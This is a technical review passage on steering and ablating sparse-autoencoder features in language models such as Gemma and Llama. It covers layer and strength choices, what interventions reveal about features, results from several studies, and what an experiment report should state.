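Editing only the last token of the prompt can affect the whole answer, because the edit changes the first word the model writes and later tokens can take in information from the edited vector through attention. Editing every token repeats the change throughout the text and also alters how the model represents the question. A researcher who has tuned the strength for one position therefore needs to test a range of strengths again before editing every token.

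If steering makes the model misunderstand the question, steering only the answer's tokens might help, because the prompt's activations would stay unchanged. The Eiffel Tower study steered every token and left the comparison between steering the prompt and steering the answer for future work.

Researchers often prefer middle layers because features there are more likely to represent a concept in general. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, while those in late layers tend to become active when the model is about to write particular words. Xie instead steered about four-fifths of the way through, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of the 9B model. AxBench tested those same layers, and its SAE features scored lower there than at an earlier layer in each model. However, Xie's task of starting a maths answer with the right word is very different from AxBench's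 task of working a concept into an essay, and may suit a later layer better.

Steering several layers requires a smaller push at each one. Adding 8.5 units of the same direction at each of five layers produces a total of 42.5 by the last of them, unless the model cancels some of it. Dividing the strength by five keeps the total at 8.5, but the earlier layers then receive a weaker push than they would from a single full-strength edit at the first layer.

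### Changing how the model picks words

Changing how tokens are sampled can keep text readable at a higher strength. The Eiffel Tower study first chose a strength, then lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. The usual version of this penalty divides a previously used token's score by 1.1 if that score is positive. A score of 11 becomes 10, which lowers the token's odds against an unused one by a factor of about 2.7.

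These settings reduced repetition and improved fluency and instruction-following without lowering the concept score. The two changes probably complement each other. A low temperature makes unlikely, disruptive words rarer, but by itself it could make loops worse, because the model picks the most likely token even more often.

Wu and colleagues avoided such penalties in AxBench and kept the temperature at 1. They acknowledge that penalties are common in steering research but consider them unfair, because ordinary users don't normally apply them. They also found that penalties could make perplexity rise more sharply. These are good reasons to leave penalties out of a comparison between steering methods, or at least to give every method the same settings, but they matter less to someone who just wants a steered model to write well.

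A repetition penalty can also harm text that needs repetition, such as program code, mathematical working, or a passage that keeps naming the Eiffel Tower. It also suppresses the clearest warning that a strength is too high, which is repetitive output, so it is safer to switch the penalty off when looking for the strength at which the output collapses.

The temperature should stay the same from the sweep to the final use. The model divides every token's score, including the part that steering added, by the temperature before calculating probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, both the original score and the part from steering are twice as large as at 1, so the strength that gave the best balance at one temperature may not give it at the other.

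## What do the results of an intervention show about a feature?

Amplifying a feature and removing it are separate tests, and the result of one doesn't imply the result of the other. If amplifying a feature makes a model write about a concept, the feature can cause that behaviour, at least at the strength the researcher used. If removing the feature stops a behaviour, the model was relying on the feature in the contexts the researcher tested.

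On a single token, zeroing and steering both move h along d, but zeroing might move it back by 3 and steering might move it forwards by 20. The two tests measure the output at different points on one curve, which need not be straight. For example, if the model already gives an answer a probability of 99%, moving h forwards can hardly raise that probability, but moving it back may lower it a lot.

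A feature can also be necessary for an output without being sufficient. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" by combining a feature for California with a feature for capital cities. Zeroing the capital-cities feature could stop the model from answering "Sacramento". Amplifying the same feature while the model writes a soup recipe might make it mention some capital cities, but there is no reason to expect Sacramento among them.

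### Steering that works where ablation does nothing

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured the opposite case in a toy network that represents 32 concepts in 8 dimensions. The concepts are artificial, so the true direction of each one is known. Some pairs of concepts had almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single feature for each of these pairs.

An ordinary encoder has no negative outputs, so such a feature is active for only one concept in the pair. Setting the feature to zero had no effect on the other concept. But subtracting a multiple of the decoder direction of one of these features raised the output for that other concept by 310 times the average change in the outputs for the remaining concepts.

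The ablation result is misleading because the network does use this direction for the silent concept. A researcher can catch this problem with little computation by counting how often the feature fires on the test inputs.

The study is mainly a critique of matching features to concepts by geometry. A common rule counts a concept as found if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts that the network represented well passed this test, but for two of them (with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998) the matching feature never fired when the concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, the matching feature failed to fire in this way for 3 of the 18 concepts that passed.

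The abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of the features that pass. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 best matches never fired, but the paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 test. The more careful rerun suggests that only a minority of matches never fire, though a match that looks perfect can still be one of them.

A small test on GPT-2 small used 83 hand-written concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their features never fired. Zeroing a matched feature affected words for its own concept a median of 1.63 times as much as words for the other concepts. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.34, so the typical match may not be specific to its concept. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and a researcher who tested it only on astronomy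 might not notice that it matched the others too.

### The case for steering in both directions

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (*Many Are My Names*, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, a small Google chat model, represents who is speaking. The speaker could be the default assistant, a role-play persona such as an English teacher or a dog, or a character in a story. They chose steering over ablation because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they knew was tied to it.

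Removing a feature can have less effect than steering with it. One proposed explanation is redundancy, both among features and across tokens: the model may recover at one position what the researcher removed at another. Steering adds a signal to whatever the other features and positions carry, so redundancy doesn't hide its effect.

The account of the preliminary check gives no numbers and doesn't explain how the team knew the behaviour was tied to the feature. If they knew it from steering, the check shows only that steering and removing the feature gave conflicting results. If a behaviour survives without a feature, the model didn't need that particular feature for it, even if the concept still matters.

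The main experiment added or subtracted twice a feature's peak activation at every token. It generated 72 texts per feature, with three samples for each combination of 12 prompts and two signs. A judge model described what had changed, and its decisions on whether a text showed the effect agreed with a human annotator's about 92% of the time.

Pushing features in both directions revealed links that amplification alone would have missed. At layer 9, 27 features made the writing more literary when amplified. Pushing six of them in the opposite direction returned the model to its assistant persona, in which it might comment on how it would play the part instead of playing it.

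However, the backward push went well beyond removing the feature. On a token where the feature is at its peak, the push moves h twice as far as zeroing would, so the assistant's return could be an effect of reversing the direction rather than of the feature's absence.

An experiment with weaker interventions partly answers this objection. The team pushed features by a quarter or half of the typical peak and measured how far the activations moved along a line from the assistant to the personas. For all 11 features of this kind, across three layers, pushing forwards moved the activations towards the personas and pushing backwards moved them towards the assistant.

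The reported p-values are mostly below one in a million, but they measure how consistent the shift was across 40 prompts, not how unusual the feature is. To measure that, the team compared each feature with 40 random ones from the same SAE, after allowing for how much each direction overlapped with the line. At their best layers, the 11 features were between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations above expectation. If the random results follow a normal distribution, about one random feature in six would do as well as the weakest of the 11.

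Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model off-distribution and that their fixed strength is a convention chosen to make effects easy to judge. They therefore draw conclusions from an effect's direction and consistency, not its size. This is sensible, but the direction can also depend on the steering strength. One of their features responded so nonlinearly in the gentler experiment that they found it hard to interpret.

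### The case for small edits

Guo and colleagues stayed closer to the activations that models produce naturally. They tested features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with a known answer, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer. They made three kinds of edit:

- Zero ablation, at every token except the first.
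- Mean ablation at the same tokens, using the feature's average for the task.
- Small steps forwards and backwards along d at the last token of the prompt, each a quarter of the standard deviation of h's component along d.

They wanted to know whether the scores researchers use to find features can predict the effects of these edits. Such scores typically measure how a feature's activation rises and falls with a behaviour on ordinary text. To get a prediction from that relationship, the team fitted a straight line, or linear probe, relating the component along d at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. The alternative predictor was the gradient, which is computed from the model itself and gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as h moves along d.

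| Model | Probe overstated the effect of small steps by | Probe predicted the sign of ablation effects | Gradient predicted the sign of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 times | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 270 times | 22% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 400 times | 17% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 times | 35% | 97% |

The probe's scores for ablation look worse than guessing because a prediction of zero effect counted as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, where many of the features never fire, so it often predicted zero. This does not explain its error on the small steps, whose effects the gradient matched almost exactly.

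A good correlation can give a bad prediction of an intervention's effect. Suppose two coordinates of h are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output. Collecting more text doesn't help if the coordinates always move together.

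Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves h in a direction in which the observed activations don't vary, no statistic calculated from those activations and their outputs can determine the edit's effect without further assumptions about the model. In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This is partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands.

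For every model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient score had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation score.

In an example that the team selected after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd was an edit only a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

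Someone reading the model's output would hardly notice a rise from 35% to 40%. This may explain part of the conflict with Danilov and colleagues, who judged steering by the text it produced. If they judged their preliminary ablations the same way, some of those ablations may have had effects too small to change the wording.

The effects of small edits don't reliably predict the effects of large ones. When features were pushed by their maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the sign of the response correctly for nearly all of them. At five times the maximum, the measured response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was 1.8 times its maximum, so useful steering can require strengths at which the prediction starts to fail. A gradient is good evidence about a feature's role in ordinary processing,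 but a researcher who plans to steer strongly has to test at that strength.

### When the result depends on layer and strength

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic effect. When they steered with a coffee feature at layer 18 and a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

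Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. This is a qualitative impression, as the team didn't have the resources to measure it systematically. The right strength also varied, with some features having no visible effect below a coefficient of 10. Three examples show how much a conclusion can depend on the setting:

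| Feature label | Prompt | Coefficient | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer |
| | | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 0 | A margarita |
| | | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| | | 8 | Hot tea, then coffee, with faulty grammar |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | 0 | Hummingbird |
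| | | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

Ronge and colleagues see these results as signs of fragility, which is a serious concern for anyone who wants to use steering as a safety control. But the experiments used a single random seed and a temperature of 0.5, so a slight change in the probabilities could change which sport appears in the output. Steering by the same amount in a random direction might also have turned baseball into soccer. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the tennis feature contributed to the change.

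Another of their tests is more convincing because the feature's activations and the intervention support the same conclusion. A feature at layer 29 has the automatic label "references to coffee", but it also fires on the word "coffin". When the team suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Both findings suggest that the feature responds to the letters "coff", so the label is wrong.

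### What a report should state

The same paper describes its intervention inconsistently. According to the main text, "clamping" multiplies the feature's output by the coefficient and adds the result to the original output. According to the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector. With a coefficient of 2, the first rule turns an activation of 3 into 9 and leaves an inactive feature at zero. The second raises the contribution from 3 to 5, or from 0 to 2. Neither is clamping in the usual sense. The coffee result fits the second rule better, unless the feature was already slightly active on "drink".

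For someone else to interpret or repeat an experiment, the report should state:

- The mode, as a formula for the change to h.
- The units of strength, along with the feature's maximum activation and the typical norm of h. A coefficient of 2 means twice the peak activation in the study by Danilov and colleagues, but apparently two raw units in the one by Ronge and colleagues.
- The layer and the token positions. Some of the features that Danilov and colleagues tested could make the assistant interrupt a role-play that had already started, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message.
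- The treatment of the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues kept it, whereas the GPT-2 test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.
- The full strength curve, with both signs and some values in the feature's natural range.
- The results for random directions under the same conditions.

The last item matters because almost any large push has some effect. Danilov and colleagues ran their steering test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, with strengths drawn from the peak values of real features. A direction passed if the judge found a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 texts, for at least two combinations of prompt type and sign. Of the random directions, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

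The kind of effect a feature has is better evidence. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no clear common effect across the different kinds of prompt, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. At layer 9, 27 of 108 real features made the writing more literary, while none of the 36 random directions did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

None of the random directions brought out the assistant either, but this comparison is less conclusive because only 8 of the 108 real features at layer 9 did. If random directions did so at the same rate, the chance of finding none among 36 would still be about 6%. At layers 17 and 22, only 5 of 225 and 2 of 196 real features brought out the assistant, so finding none among 30 and 20 random directions is unsurprising. Researchers need many more random directions than this to support a claim about a rare effect.

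A vector with random coordinates is a weak control because it usually doesn't correspond to any concept. If the feature under study has a stronger effect than a random vector, that may show only that the feature represents some concept. Other features from the same SAE provide a stricter test, because they push the model towards real concepts. The researcher should apply them at the same strength and positions, and on the same prompts, as the feature under study, and should hide from the judge which intervention produced each text.
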